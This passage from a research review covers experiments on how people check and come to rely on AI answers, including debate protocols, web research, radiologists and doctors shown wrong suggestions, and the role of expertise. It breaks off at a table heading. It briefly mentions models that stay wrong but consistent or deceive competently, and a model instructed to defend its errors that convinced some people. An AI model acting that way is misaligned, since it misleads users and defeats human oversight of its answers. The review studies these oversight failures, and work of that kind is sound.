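The group that read both arguments had a worse Brier score (p = .006), which measures how far people's stated probabilities were from the truth. Recchia and colleagues explain that the other group was more confident in the model's answers and usually deferred to it, which improved its score because the model was right 75 percent of the time. They add that this result may not hold with a less accurate model. They also cite an experiment by Kenton and colleagues in which weak language models were the judges. Showing both sides helped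 those judges when the overseen model was wrong but hurt them when it was right.

People still didn't beat the model because they didn't reject its wrong guesses at a high enough rate compared with its right ones. Each person had one question on which the model's guess was wrong, and 72 of the 192 people, or 37.5 percent, ended up right on it (h). Given their overall accuracy of 71 percent, people must have rejected about 18 percent of the right guesses (f). The rejection rate for wrong guesses was therefore about 2.1 times the rate for right ones, but it has to be more than 3 times as high to beat a model that is right 75 percent of the time. Offering a £6 bonus for effective questioning made no significant difference.

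Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations to find out how people had avoided the model's mistake.

| What happened | Conversations |
|---|---|
| The person drew out contradictions, combined what they learned by probing, or both | 40 |
| The chatbot supported the right answer and didn't clearly contradict itself later | 20 |
| The person learned nothing useful | 6 |
| The person apparently gave the opposite answer to the one they intended | 4 |
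| The person already knew the answer | 1 |
| The person broke the rules by asking an outside source | 1 |

Drawing out a contradiction is a falsifying check, since two incompatible claims can't both be true. One way is to ask for the facts behind an answer in a new conversation and see whether they fit it. The 40 conversations show that people can catch errors this way, but not how often this works. Recchia and colleagues didn't report a similar analysis of the 120 conversations that ended with a wrong answer, and people may have probed just as hard in those. Contradictions can also appear when the chatbot's first answer was right, and they would then push people towards the wrong one.

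Recchia and colleagues warn that simply looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that is wrong but consistent, or one that deceives competently. Liu and colleagues found something similar when they told their model to stand by its errors, and some participants who challenged it ended up convinced. Even the most successful questioning in Recchia and colleagues' experiment may not have been a better way to judge the model's claims. When GPT-3.5 imitated one participant's long conversations, it answered 84.9 percent of new questions correctly, compared with its usual 75 percent. Recchia and colleagues think the long exchanges gave the model more room to correct itself.

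### Has anyone scored the direction of people's checks?

None of these AI studies classified each person's checks as looking for support or for errors and then tested how that related to how well the person relied on the AI. Leung and Urminsky come closest to classifying checks this way, but they measured beliefs about questions without a fixed answer. The experiments with pathologists and symptom descriptions measured how people responded to agreement and didn't let them choose what evidence to look for.

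Researchers outside AI have made this link. Besides Wason's experiment, Rosbach and colleagues describe a study by Mendel and colleagues in which 13 percent of psychiatrists searched for information in a way that favoured their first diagnosis, and those psychiatrists were more likely to reach a wrong diagnosis. Their way of searching may have caused the mistakes, but less skilled psychiatrists may also have been more likely both to search this way and to be wrong.

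Ordinary logs make it difficult to score whether people are looking for support or for errors, because they may open the same page for either purpose. Ruth might open her warranty to find the words "water-resistant", which would support the AI's answer, or to check whether the exclusions contradict it. The log would show the same visit in both cases.

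## Can checking raise confidence without raising accuracy?

After checking an AI's answer, people can be more confident in it but no more likely to be right. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people researched each answer online for about 20 minutes. They became more confident in the AI's answers even when those answers were wrong, and they would have scored about as well by accepting every answer without research.

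### Twenty minutes of research per question

Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom who had already done well on a short version of the task. Over several weeks, each answered 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. The researchers had written or reworded the questions so that nobody could find an answer by pasting the question into a search engine.

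For each question, participants stated how likely each option was to be right. They then read an answer, with its reasoning, from an early version of GPT-4, and stated the probabilities again. Finally, they researched the question online while recording their screens, and gave a third set of probabilities. They could not use other chatbots. The AI was right on 75 percent of the questions, but participants knew only that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

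About half of the participants, chosen at random, also received research questions that the AI wrote to help them test its answer. A separate group of ten people used only the web and never saw the AI's answers.

| Group | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| AI answer | 0.74 | 0.04 |
| AI answer and research questions | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| Web only (10 people) | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Accepting every AI answer | 0.75 | – |

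The first two groups did not differ significantly (p = .19). The researchers did not assign the web-only group at random, and it had only ten people, so the 95 percent interval for its average runs from about 0.64 to 0.82. Its scores varied much more. Two of the ten scored 0.90 and 0.88, higher than all 106 people who saw the AI's answers, and another two scored 0.50 and 0.58, lower than 98 percent of them. Seeing the AI's answers may have moved everyone's scores towards the AI's score, which would raise the scores of weak researchers and lower those of strong ones, but four people are too few to establish that.

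After their research, participants in both main groups were more confident in the AI's answer than they had been after reading it, whether the answer was right or wrong. This also happened in a second wave of 39 participants, who earned a $15 bonus for each right answer. The bonus was a weak safeguard against overconfidence, though, because it depended only on which option participants favoured, not on how sure they were. Someone who was 60 percent sure of a right answer earned as much as someone who was 95 percent sure, and being 95 percent sure of a wrong answer carried no extra penalty.

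The research was of some use, since the web-only group did far better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Among people who saw the AI's answers, belief moved 0.72 log-odds further towards the AI's answer when it was right than when it was wrong (p < .001). Recchia and colleagues also found that belief in the right option rose on average, but that average is less informative than the difference between right and wrong answers. Someone whose belief in every AI answer rose by one unit of log-odds would gain a unit of belief in the right option on the 36 questions the AI got right and lose one on the 12 it got wrong. Their belief in the right option would rise by half a unit on average, although they had learned nothing about which answers were wrong.

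The AI's research questions did not help people catch its errors. People who received the questions shifted towards wrong answers as much as the other group did, but shifted less towards right ones. They were also less accurate in the first wave (0.72 against 0.74, p = .027), but not in the second.

### Was the rise in confidence a mistake?

Confidence can properly rise while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a person's own research leads them to the right option 73 percent of the time, the AI is right 75 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. As with the symptom descriptions, the person should become more confident when the two agree. When they disagree, the AI's answer is still slightly more likely to be right, so the person should go with it and should still be right 75 percent of the time overall.

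It can even be reasonable to become more confident in an answer that is wrong. Suppose each AI answer contains six claims. All six are true in a right answer, and exactly one is false in a wrong answer. A person picks three claims at random and checks them perfectly. Every right answer passes, and so does half of the wrong ones, because the false claim is often among the three that the person didn't check. If the AI is right 75 percent of the time,

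belief after a pass = 0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5) = 0.857

Someone who checks three claims in a wrong answer, finds them all true and raises their confidence from 75 to 86 percent has made no mistake in reasoning.

In the other half of the wrong answers, the person finds the false claim and should reject the answer. The table shows both cases in log-odds. It limits beliefs to between 1 and 99 percent, as Recchia and colleagues do, because a belief of zero has infinite log-odds.

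| Check of a wrong answer | Share | Belief afterwards | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three claims are true | 50% | 85.7% | +0.69 |
| One claim is false | 50% | 1% | −5.69 |
| Average | | | −2.50 |

The average falls because the occasional pass is only mild evidence for the answer, while finding a false claim is very strong evidence against it. The same is true of any informative check, provided the person gives each result its proper weight. By Bayes' rule, a result should change the log-odds that an answer is right by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, here the probability of the result if the answer is right divided by its probability if the answer is wrong. Over all wrong answers, then,

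average change = Σ P(result | wrong) × ln[P(result | right) ÷ P(result | wrong)]

The logarithm of a number is never greater than the number minus one. Substituting this bound for each logarithm shows that the sum is at most the total of P(result | right) minus the total of P(result | wrong), which is at most 1 − 1 = 0. The average change is therefore negative unless the check gives the person no information, in which case it is zero.

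This gives a test of whether people update their beliefs well. An average rise in confidence across all wrong answers suggests that people gave too much weight to supporting results or too little to contrary ones, though a rise on one wrong answer does not show this. The test works even if people began by trusting the AI too little, because the formula does not include their starting belief.

The participants in the experiment failed this test, but they may still have weighed the results sensibly. To weigh a result properly, a person has to know how often it turns up when the answer is wrong. Only 12 of the 48 AI answers were wrong, and GPT-4 may have got some of those wrong because material on the web was misleading. Someone with a realistic idea of how often web material is misleading on ordinary questions could update sensibly and still become more confident in those 12 answers.

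Expert reviews of the wrong answers provide some evidence against this. For each answer, the experts judged that at least one of the AI's research questions was likely to lead a non-expert towards the right option. Non-experts therefore seem to have been able to find useful evidence, even if misleading pages were easier to find. Poor updating is the more likely explanation, but the experiment does not rule out the other.

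### Confirming part of an answer

Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants became more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. They call this confirmation bias, but it can happen without a one-sided search. In the example with six claims, a person might check three at random and then forget that the other three are unchecked. If they end up 97 percent sure, they have treated a check that catches half of all errors as if it caught about 90 percent.

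One of the Lojban questions shows how easily this could happen. The task was to choose the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed in only one word, *klaku* or *krixa*, so the answer depended entirely on what those words mean. The AI explained the opening words, said that *klaku* means crying and *krixa* means screaming, and chose *klaku*.

The AI then wrote six research questions for this answer. The first two were about the meanings of *klaku* and *krixa*, and the AI rightly marked them as high priority. The next two were about words that appeared in both options. A participant who looked up the opening and confirmed that it means "At the funeral, I" would have verified one of the AI's claims without learning which option was right. Across all the questions, the experts judged that only about 40 percent of the AI's suggestions would lead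 a non-expert to productive research.

Partial confirmation therefore fits the materials and the rise in confidence. But it remains a hypothesis, because Recchia and colleagues don't report which claims each person confirmed or how their confidence changed after each one.

### When sources repeat the same mistake

A check can also mislead people when the sources they find share an error. The experiment in which encouragement to search online increased belief in false news was the first of five that Aslett and colleagues published in *Nature*. Panels of six professional fact-checkers decided which popular articles were true and which were false or misleading. Participants, all in the United States, then judged the same articles. The table covers the first four experiments.

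| Experiment | Comparison | Rise in false articles rated true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People encouraged to search, and people not encouraged | 5.7 points |
| 2 | The same people before and after searching | 7.1 points |
| 3 | As in 2, but three to six months after publication | 6.6 points |
| 4 | As in 2, with articles about COVID-19 | 6.7 points |

These rises amount to about a fifth of the original level of belief. In the second experiment, 17.6 percent of people who had correctly rated an article as false changed their verdict to true after searching, while 5.8 percent of those who had rated it true changed their verdict to false. Some people might change their verdict just because they rate an article twice, and the second, third and fourth experiments had no group that rated articles twice without searching. The first experiment avoided this problem by comparing separate groups, and it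 found a similar effect.

Searching also increased belief in true articles from low-quality outlets, but had no consistent effect on belief in true articles from mainstream ones. It therefore made people more likely to believe articles from low-quality outlets, whether the articles were true or false. Looking only at the results for true articles would make searching seem to help people judge accuracy.

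To find out why, Aslett and colleagues recorded the top ten Google results that people in the fifth experiment's search group saw. People who got low-quality results were more likely to believe false articles, but high-quality results had no such association. The researchers connect this with "data voids", topics on which a search engine has little reliable material to return. Low-quality outlets often reuse one another's stories and distinctive phrases, so searching for one of these phrases can bring up several copies of the same falsehood.

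Copies can make a reader overconfident if the reader counts them as separate evidence. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a page is twice as likely to support the claim if it's true than if it's false. Three independent pages that support the claim should raise the reader's belief from 50 to 89 percent. If the second and third pages are copies of the first, belief should rise only to 67 percent.

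The first four experiments give good evidence that searching can increase belief in false news, but the evidence for this explanation is weaker. People chose their own search terms, so those who saw low-quality results may have differed in other ways too. And a single misleading page could persuade a reader without any miscounting.

Searching can also make misleading content seem less credible. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated the credibility of misleading videos before and after searching the internet, and their average rating of the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The difference may come from what people found, how sceptical they already were, or both.

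If a chatbot invents a warranty term for Ruth's phone, there probably won't be a network of websites repeating it, as there can be with false news. But if the chatbot took its mistake from a popular web page, a search for the claim may lead Ruth back to that page, which would look like a second source even though it's where the chatbot got the claim.

### Explanations that sound right

An explanation can make readers feel that a claim has already been checked. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to each judge whether 20 claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims to fool readers. One group saw only the claims, a second also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, and a third saw the claims with a short explanation that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had written based on the same passages. Two more groups saw other combinations.

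The explanations saved time without an obvious loss of accuracy overall. People who read them were right on 74 percent of claims and took about one minute per claim, while people who read the passages were right on 73 percent and took two and a half minutes. With no help, people were right on 59 percent. But people's accuracy differed greatly between claims that ChatGPT judged correctly and claims that it got wrong.

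| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |

People who saw ChatGPT's explanations would have been slightly more accurate if they had always accepted its verdict. They rejected 35 percent of the wrong verdicts and 13 percent of the right ones, a ratio of about 2.7. Because ChatGPT was right on 78 percent of the claims, they needed a ratio above 3.5 to be more accurate than ChatGPT. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Many said an explanation had convinced them, especially if it quoted the passages, even when the quotations or the reasoning were wrong. Others said they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

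One of the other groups saw the passages and the explanation together, and did no better than people who saw the passages alone. This is less surprising given that ChatGPT had worked from the same passages, which lacked some of the evidence needed for a verdict on 18.5 percent of the claims. Another group saw an argument for each verdict. They were less likely to be misled by a wrong explanation, but did no better overall than people with the passages.

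These results concern which verdicts people accepted. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) gives more direct evidence about confidence. People in its experiments usually overestimated how likely a language model's answers were to be right, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. This is the best evidence that the text itself can produce unwarranted confidence, but it doesn't show that long explanations have the same effect on someone who then looks for evidence elsewhere.

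The researchers also found a partial remedy. The lead author, Mark Steyvers, describes two problems, according to his university (UC Irvine, 2025). The "calibration gap" is the difference between how accurate a model is and how accurate people think it is. The "discrimination gap" is the difference between how well people and models can tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers narrowed both gaps by changing the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence in each answer.

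People may take understanding an answer as a sign that it's correct. Yazan and colleagues describe a study by Mayerhofer and colleagues in which people who mainly used chatbots were more confident even when their accuracy was low. Some considered the chatbot more reliable than a web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense", though false answers can do both.

### Feeling able to spot the errors

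Signs of uncertainty are supposed to prevent this by showing people where an AI may be wrong. But people can feel that such a sign helps them without becoming better at rejecting wrong answers, so researchers need to measure the feeling and the behaviour separately. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), an experiment in which 210 people directed an AI's moves on a board, offers a way to separate how people judge moves from how they act on them:

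rating discrimination = average correctness rating of right moves − average correctness rating of wrong moves

action discrimination = P(accept | right move) − P(accept | wrong move)

A person who rates wrong moves as more doubtful but accepts them as often as right ones has some rating discrimination and no action discrimination. Action discrimination also falls when caution leads people to reject right moves. People accepted 79.0 percent of right moves when the AI's messages were generic and 73.7 percent when they were hedged. Hedging could therefore improve action discrimination only if it reduced acceptance of wrong moves by more than 5.3 points.

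The fact-checking study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* suggests that people's feelings and behaviour can differ. Of its 208 participants, 64 percent opened both evidence documents for every claim they judged, and only three people never opened any. When the AI's advice was wrong, participants still followed it 36 percent of the time. One group saw explanations of the AI's uncertainty, another saw explanations of its verdict, and a third saw no explanation. The last row is calculated from the group averages above it.

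| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Followed wrong advice | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| d′ | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Participants found the explanations helpful, particularly for identifying when the AI's output was less reliable. But they told right advice from wrong almost equally well with either kind of explanation or with none. People who saw the verdict explained were more willing to follow any advice, and those who saw the uncertainty explained were slightly less willing. With only about 70 people in each group, a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

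More detail about uncertainty can also be hard to use. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), some participants described marks on individual uncertain words as an "attention guide" for what to verify, while others called them "visual noise". Many took uncertainty as a signal to slow down and cross-check. But some noticed that the AI's stated certainty did not always match the quality of its answers. When it doesn't match, people may check the wrong part of an answer, and the unmarked parts may seem safer than they are.

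### Taking effort as evidence

People may also become more confident because they have worked hard on a question, and sometimes they are right to. If Ruth spends 20 minutes on a search that would uncover 80 percent of her chatbot's errors and finds nothing wrong, her confidence that its answer is correct should rise from 75 to about 94 percent. If the same 20 minutes would uncover only 10 percent of errors, her confidence should rise to just 77 percent. Both searches take the same time and are equally tiring, and she may not know which kind she has done.

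The most relevant evidence comes from an online fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026). Participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own evidence, and less because they had too little confidence in the AI. Someone who overrates their own evidence will too often reject good advice that conflicts with it, and will become too confident when the advice agrees with it. Most of the AI's answers in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues were right, so agreement should have been common.

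That doesn't show that the effort itself causes the overconfidence. Agarwal and colleagues also found that people put in less effort when the AI was confident, so effort and confidence in an answer don't always rise together. *Keeping Agents Honest* (Asisof, Sou and Nißen, 2026) reports that verification improved people's experience of using an AI agent, but that isn't evidence that it improved their judgment. Recchia and colleagues asked everyone to aim for about 20 minutes of research, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the time spent from the effect of what people found.

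A direct test would give two groups the same documents but make only one group search for them. If the searchers became more confident without becoming more accurate, the effort of searching would be the likely cause. Effort has the least evidence of these explanations for unwarranted confidence.

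## How much does catching errors depend on knowing the subject?

Someone can read every page carefully, looking for errors rather than support, and still miss a mistake because they don't know the subject well enough to recognise it. A strong claim about expertise is that people without subject knowledge can't find the error, however hard they try. A weaker claim is that knowledge makes checking more effective, so someone who knows the subject finds more errors in the same ten minutes.

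Suppose a pharmacist and a patient both check a chatbot's advice about medicines. The pharmacist catches half of the wrong answers she checks, and the patient catches one in ten. If both go from checking 30 percent of answers to 60 percent, the pharmacist catches 15 more of every 100 wrong answers and the patient catches three more. This example fits the weaker claim, because under the strong claim the patient would catch no wrong answers, however many he checked.

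Research on doctors' mistakes supports the idea that care alone isn't enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as cognitive biases do. Efforts to correct only the biases have had inconsistent results.

### Four things called expertise

People use the word "expertise" for at least four different things, which can have different effects on checking.

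| Kind of expertise | Example with Ruth's phone | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the subject | Knowing that many phone warranties exclude liquid damage | A wrong answer looks odd before she checks anything |
| Skill at the task | Finding the right warranty and interpreting its exclusions | Her check reaches the evidence that matters |
| Knowledge of how AI fails | Knowing that a chatbot may repeat its mistake when asked if it is sure | She avoids useless checks |
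| A feeling of familiarity | Having owned several phones of the same brand | The answer may seem right when it isn't |

Studies of professionals usually compare people by years of experience. Experience brings both subject knowledge and skill, so these studies can't show which of the two helps. Experienced professionals may also not know how AI fails.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Very experienced radiologists resist wrong AI suggestions better than beginners do, but they still get many of those cases wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that helps doctors decide on next steps. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

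| Radiologists | Number | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to the Radiological Society of North America's summary, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). They were more than twice as likely as the beginners to rate a mammogram correctly despite a wrong suggestion. General scepticism doesn't seem to explain this. When the suggestion was right, all three groups gave a different, and therefore wrong, rating in about 18 to 20 percent of cases. A more sceptical group would have done so more often.

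Even so, the very experienced radiologists did only slightly better than they would have by accepting every suggestion. If the rates in the table hold for the last 40 mammograms, they rated about 71 percent correctly, rather than 70 percent. The other two groups would have scored about 62 and 64 percent, so they would have done better by accepting every suggestion.

The very experienced group had only five members, so the 95 percent interval around their 45.5 percent runs from about 34 to 57 percent. Sánchez points out that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. So the results can't show how often wrong suggestions mislead radiologists in routine screening. The table also compares wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestion. Right suggestions probably raised accuracy, so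 wrong ones may explain only part of the drop.

A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did compare readings with and without AI. Nine readers checked the same scans of brain arteries both ways, looking for aneurysms, which are bulges that can burst. The table covers scans on which the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there.

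| Readers | Rated scan unremarkable without AI | Rated scan unremarkable with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Without the AI, the three groups did almost equally well on these scans, so the beginners' ability to read them unaided can't explain why the false marks affected them so much more. Perhaps they could see that a scan looked normal but weren't sure enough to disagree with the AI. Some of the false marks were on unusual but harmless vessel shapes, which an experienced reader is more likely to have seen before. But each group had only three readers, and the very experienced ones may have ignored the AI altogether, in which case they would also have gained nothing from its correct marks.

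Experience helps less when the AI misses a problem than when it flags one that isn't there. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. The same readers handled false marks well, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), a trade publication. Trained readers can judge a spot the AI has marked, but they have no mark to guide them to a cancer it missed.

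### Doctors given wrong chatbot advice

Training in how AI fails doesn't fully protect doctors from wrong advice either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary medical resources. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

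| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups received unaltered advice. If the two groups did equally well on those three, and the cases were about equally hard, the doctors who received the errors chose the right diagnosis in about 62 percent of the altered cases. They therefore avoided more of the errors than they followed, though some may not have looked at the advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of the participants in each group consulted the chatbot.

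The trial doesn't show that the training was useless, because untrained doctors might have done worse. As Sánchez notes, every participant had taken the course, so there was no untrained group to compare them with.

Training about AI may also address only part of the problem. Sánchez describes another experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. If doctors struggle to judge advice from any source when they are unsure of the diagnosis, a course on the weaknesses of chatbots will be of limited help.

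Doctors can also rate advice poorly without finding a better answer. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors diagnosed patients with rare blood diseases, saw a language model's answer, and tried again. When the model's answer was misleading, they tended to rate it neutral or negative, but their own second answers often stayed the same or got worse. Showing them the model's reasoning didn't reduce the effect. The size of the effect is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval for the odds ratio of about 6 to almost 5,900. An unchanged answer also does no harm if it was already right. But many doctors know little about rare diseases, so they may suspect an answer is wrong without being able to find a better one.

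Doctors' knowledge doesn't ensure that they accept good advice either. Sánchez describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4, an older model. The doctors' median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, while the model alone scored 92 percent. Goh and colleagues say the doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or prompted the model badly, but the trial didn't test either explanation.

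People with the least knowledge may gain the most from AI and still be unable to tell when it has misled them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. The largest gains were among those who had done worst at first, though some of them would probably have improved on a second attempt without AI. Both the students who improved and those who got worse reported more influence from the AI than students whose accuracy did not change. They seem to have known that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether it had improved their answers.

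### Feeling familiar and knowing about chatbots

Feeling familiar with a topic can make people worse at catching errors. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants could check a chatbot's answers online. They rated how familiar they were with each question's topic and how well they understood seven terms related to AI and chatbots, the study's measure of chatbot literacy. The numbers below are changes in log-odds for a one-standard-deviation rise, with p-values in brackets.

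| | Familiarity with the topic | Chatbot literacy |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot wrong: person chose the right answer | −0.45 (.005) | 0.41 (.012) |
| Chatbot wrong: person agreed with it | 0.42 (.008) | −0.15 (.372) |
| Chatbot right: person chose the right answer | 0.35 (.037) | −0.15 (.402) |

For someone with a 50 percent chance of answering correctly when the chatbot is wrong, higher familiarity lowers that chance to about 39 percent, and higher literacy raises it to about 60 percent.

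Participants who rated themselves more familiar with a topic agreed with the chatbot more often, whether it was right or wrong, as did those who trusted chatbots more. The familiarity ratings therefore seem to reflect a readiness to accept answers more than real knowledge. Participants also gave these ratings after answering, so those who found the chatbot's explanation convincing may have felt more familiar with the topic because of it.

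Chatbot literacy didn't significantly predict whether people opened web pages (p = .201), opened other AI sources (p = .317) or sent the chatbot a message (p = .425). Yazan and colleagues conclude that chatbot literacy affects how well people evaluate information, not whether they check it. All three estimates were positive but imprecise, so people with higher chatbot literacy may have checked somewhat more often.

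A stronger reason to accept their conclusion is that their model of accuracy includes the number of pages, AI sources and messages. So the 0.41 comes from comparing people who made about the same number of checks. Those with higher literacy must have differed in some other way, perhaps by opening better pages or understanding them better.

People with higher AI literacy didn't agree with the chatbot's errors significantly less often, but they did give more right answers. They may have been better at choosing a replacement after rejecting a wrong answer, since each question had three other options. This explanation is tentative because the estimate for agreement is imprecise. The literacy measure also has a weakness, because people who say they understand AI terms may simply be better informed in general.

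### Errors that need no expertise

Catching errors does not generally require subject knowledge, and people without it catch many of them. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who could consult the full article rejected most of the wrong answers, and their success depended more on reading the article than on knowing zoology.

These checks work because the person can compare the answer with a record that settles it. Ruth doesn't need to know anything about warranties to read that hers excludes liquid damage. Checking arithmetic or running a program can work the same way, although this claim is based more on reasoning than on experiments. Anyone who can use a calculator can find that a chatbot added a column of figures incorrectly, and anyone who runs a faulty program can see it crash.

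The same checks fail when the mistake lies in something that the person has to know already.

| Error that a simple check exposes | Similar error that needs background knowledge |
|---|---|
| A quotation that isn't in the report | A real quotation that uses a technical term in an unusual sense |
| A total that doesn't match the figures | A correct calculation from the wrong formula |
| A program that crashes | A program that runs but counts missing incomes as zero |
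| A listed side effect that isn't in the leaflet | A danger that neither the answer nor the leaflet mentions |

In the study by Zheng and colleagues, the student who divided by 20 instead of 293 could have repeated the division and got the same wrong result every time. Only someone who knew that the formula needs a temperature in kelvin would have seen the problem.

One such question, used by Yazan and colleagues, asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The right answer was 2009, but the chatbot said 2000, when Estonia created a legal basis for internet access without calling it a human right. Someone who looked up Estonia would have found a real law from 2000, and to reject the answer they had to notice that a legal basis for access isn't the same as a human right. Participants did worse on this question than on any other, and Yazan and colleagues attribute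 its difficulty partly to the legal terminology.

Finding an error often takes both knowledge of the subject and a look at the source. In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) watched six people with food-science experience use a tool that displays the evidence behind a chatbot's answers. One doubted a claim that blueberries contain curcumin, a compound found in turmeric. In the source, researchers had injected curcumin into blueberries as an experimental treatment. Anyone could have understood the source, but someone who knew nothing about food chemistry would have had little reason to open it.

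Another participant noticed that the chatbot's answer mentioned honey, although the evidence it had retrieved didn't. Spotting this didn't require knowing any food science, but it showed only that the retrieved evidence didn't support the claim, which could still have been true.

Lee and colleagues say that even with checks like these, nothing on the screen suggests a problem if the evidence leaves out relevant information that the user doesn't know about. Two of their participants noticed that the evidence left out doses and concentrations, which they needed to judge whether a food was harmful. A beginner might have taken the same evidence as complete. The study didn't measure accuracy, so it shows how knowledge can help but not how often it does.

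The difficulty of checking may also explain why professionals do well with some AI tools and badly with others. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify independently. Sánchez suggests that AI helps in tasks such as finding growths during a colonoscopy because a doctor can easily inspect the marked spot. Checking a full diagnosis takes much of the same reasoning as making one from scratch. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis that no trial has yet tested.

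Even experts who check carefully cannot detect some errors. Sánchez cites a system that hundreds of American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays found that the system missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not measure how often the system failed.

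### Checking less and catching more

An expert can check fewer answers than a beginner and still catch more errors, because the expert recognises some errors at once and is better at choosing which other answers to check. The table shows an invented example in which an expert and a beginner each receive the same 100 answers, 20 of them wrong.

| | Expert | Beginner |
|---|---|---|
| Errors recognised without a check | 10 | 0 |
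| Answers checked | 15 | 60 |
| Errors among the checked answers | 6 | 12 |
| Errors caught by checking | 5 | 4 |
| Total errors caught | 15 | 4 |

Checking helps both the beginner and the expert, and the beginner would catch six or seven errors by checking everything. But the beginner checks four times as many answers as the expert and catches about a quarter as many errors, so a researcher who compared the two would conclude that people who check more catch fewer errors. The expert could also quickly reject some right answers, so a study would have to count those too.

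Daniel may have made this kind of judgment when he rejected the warranty claim in twenty seconds, since he remembered what the repair shop had told him. Prior knowledge may also explain why short conversations were associated with right answers on the exam questions that Bowman and colleagues used.

The breast-screening readers show more directly that a drop in looking time can go with a serious loss of accuracy in one situation and little or none in another. They looked less at cancers that the AI had missed and detected far fewer of them, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Diagnostic Imaging reports that they also spent less time looking when the AI had marked something harmless, but they still judged those cases well.

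People can also check only briefly because of false confidence, which may be why those with only a little relevant knowledge asked for the least information in the experiment on diagnosing diseases. Researchers can't tell from a log whether someone stopped because they had recognised the answer or because the topic felt familiar. They would need to test separately what each person knows, and self-ratings are a poor substitute for such a test.

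To test the weaker claim directly, researchers would have to compare how much extra checking raises the share of errors caught by people who know the subject and by people who don't. No published experiment seems to have done this with AI advice. Dratsch and colleagues compared radiologists with different levels of experience but didn't vary how much they checked. Yazan and colleagues measured both checking and literacy but estimated a separate effect for each, without testing whether one changed the effect of the other.

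The closest evidence comes from the experiments on false news by Aslett and colleagues. Yazan and colleagues note that people with lower digital literacy were especially likely to come across unreliable results when they searched, so the same search effort may have given them worse evidence. But that is a difference in search skill, and it doesn't show whether knowing an article's subject would have made their searches more useful.

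## What should a study measure instead of effort alone?

Researchers can separately measure each of the four steps from a check to a correct decision. Blanchard and colleagues similarly recommend that studies record scepticism, attempted verification, successful verification and reliance separately.

| Step | Measure | What the study needs |
|---|---|---|
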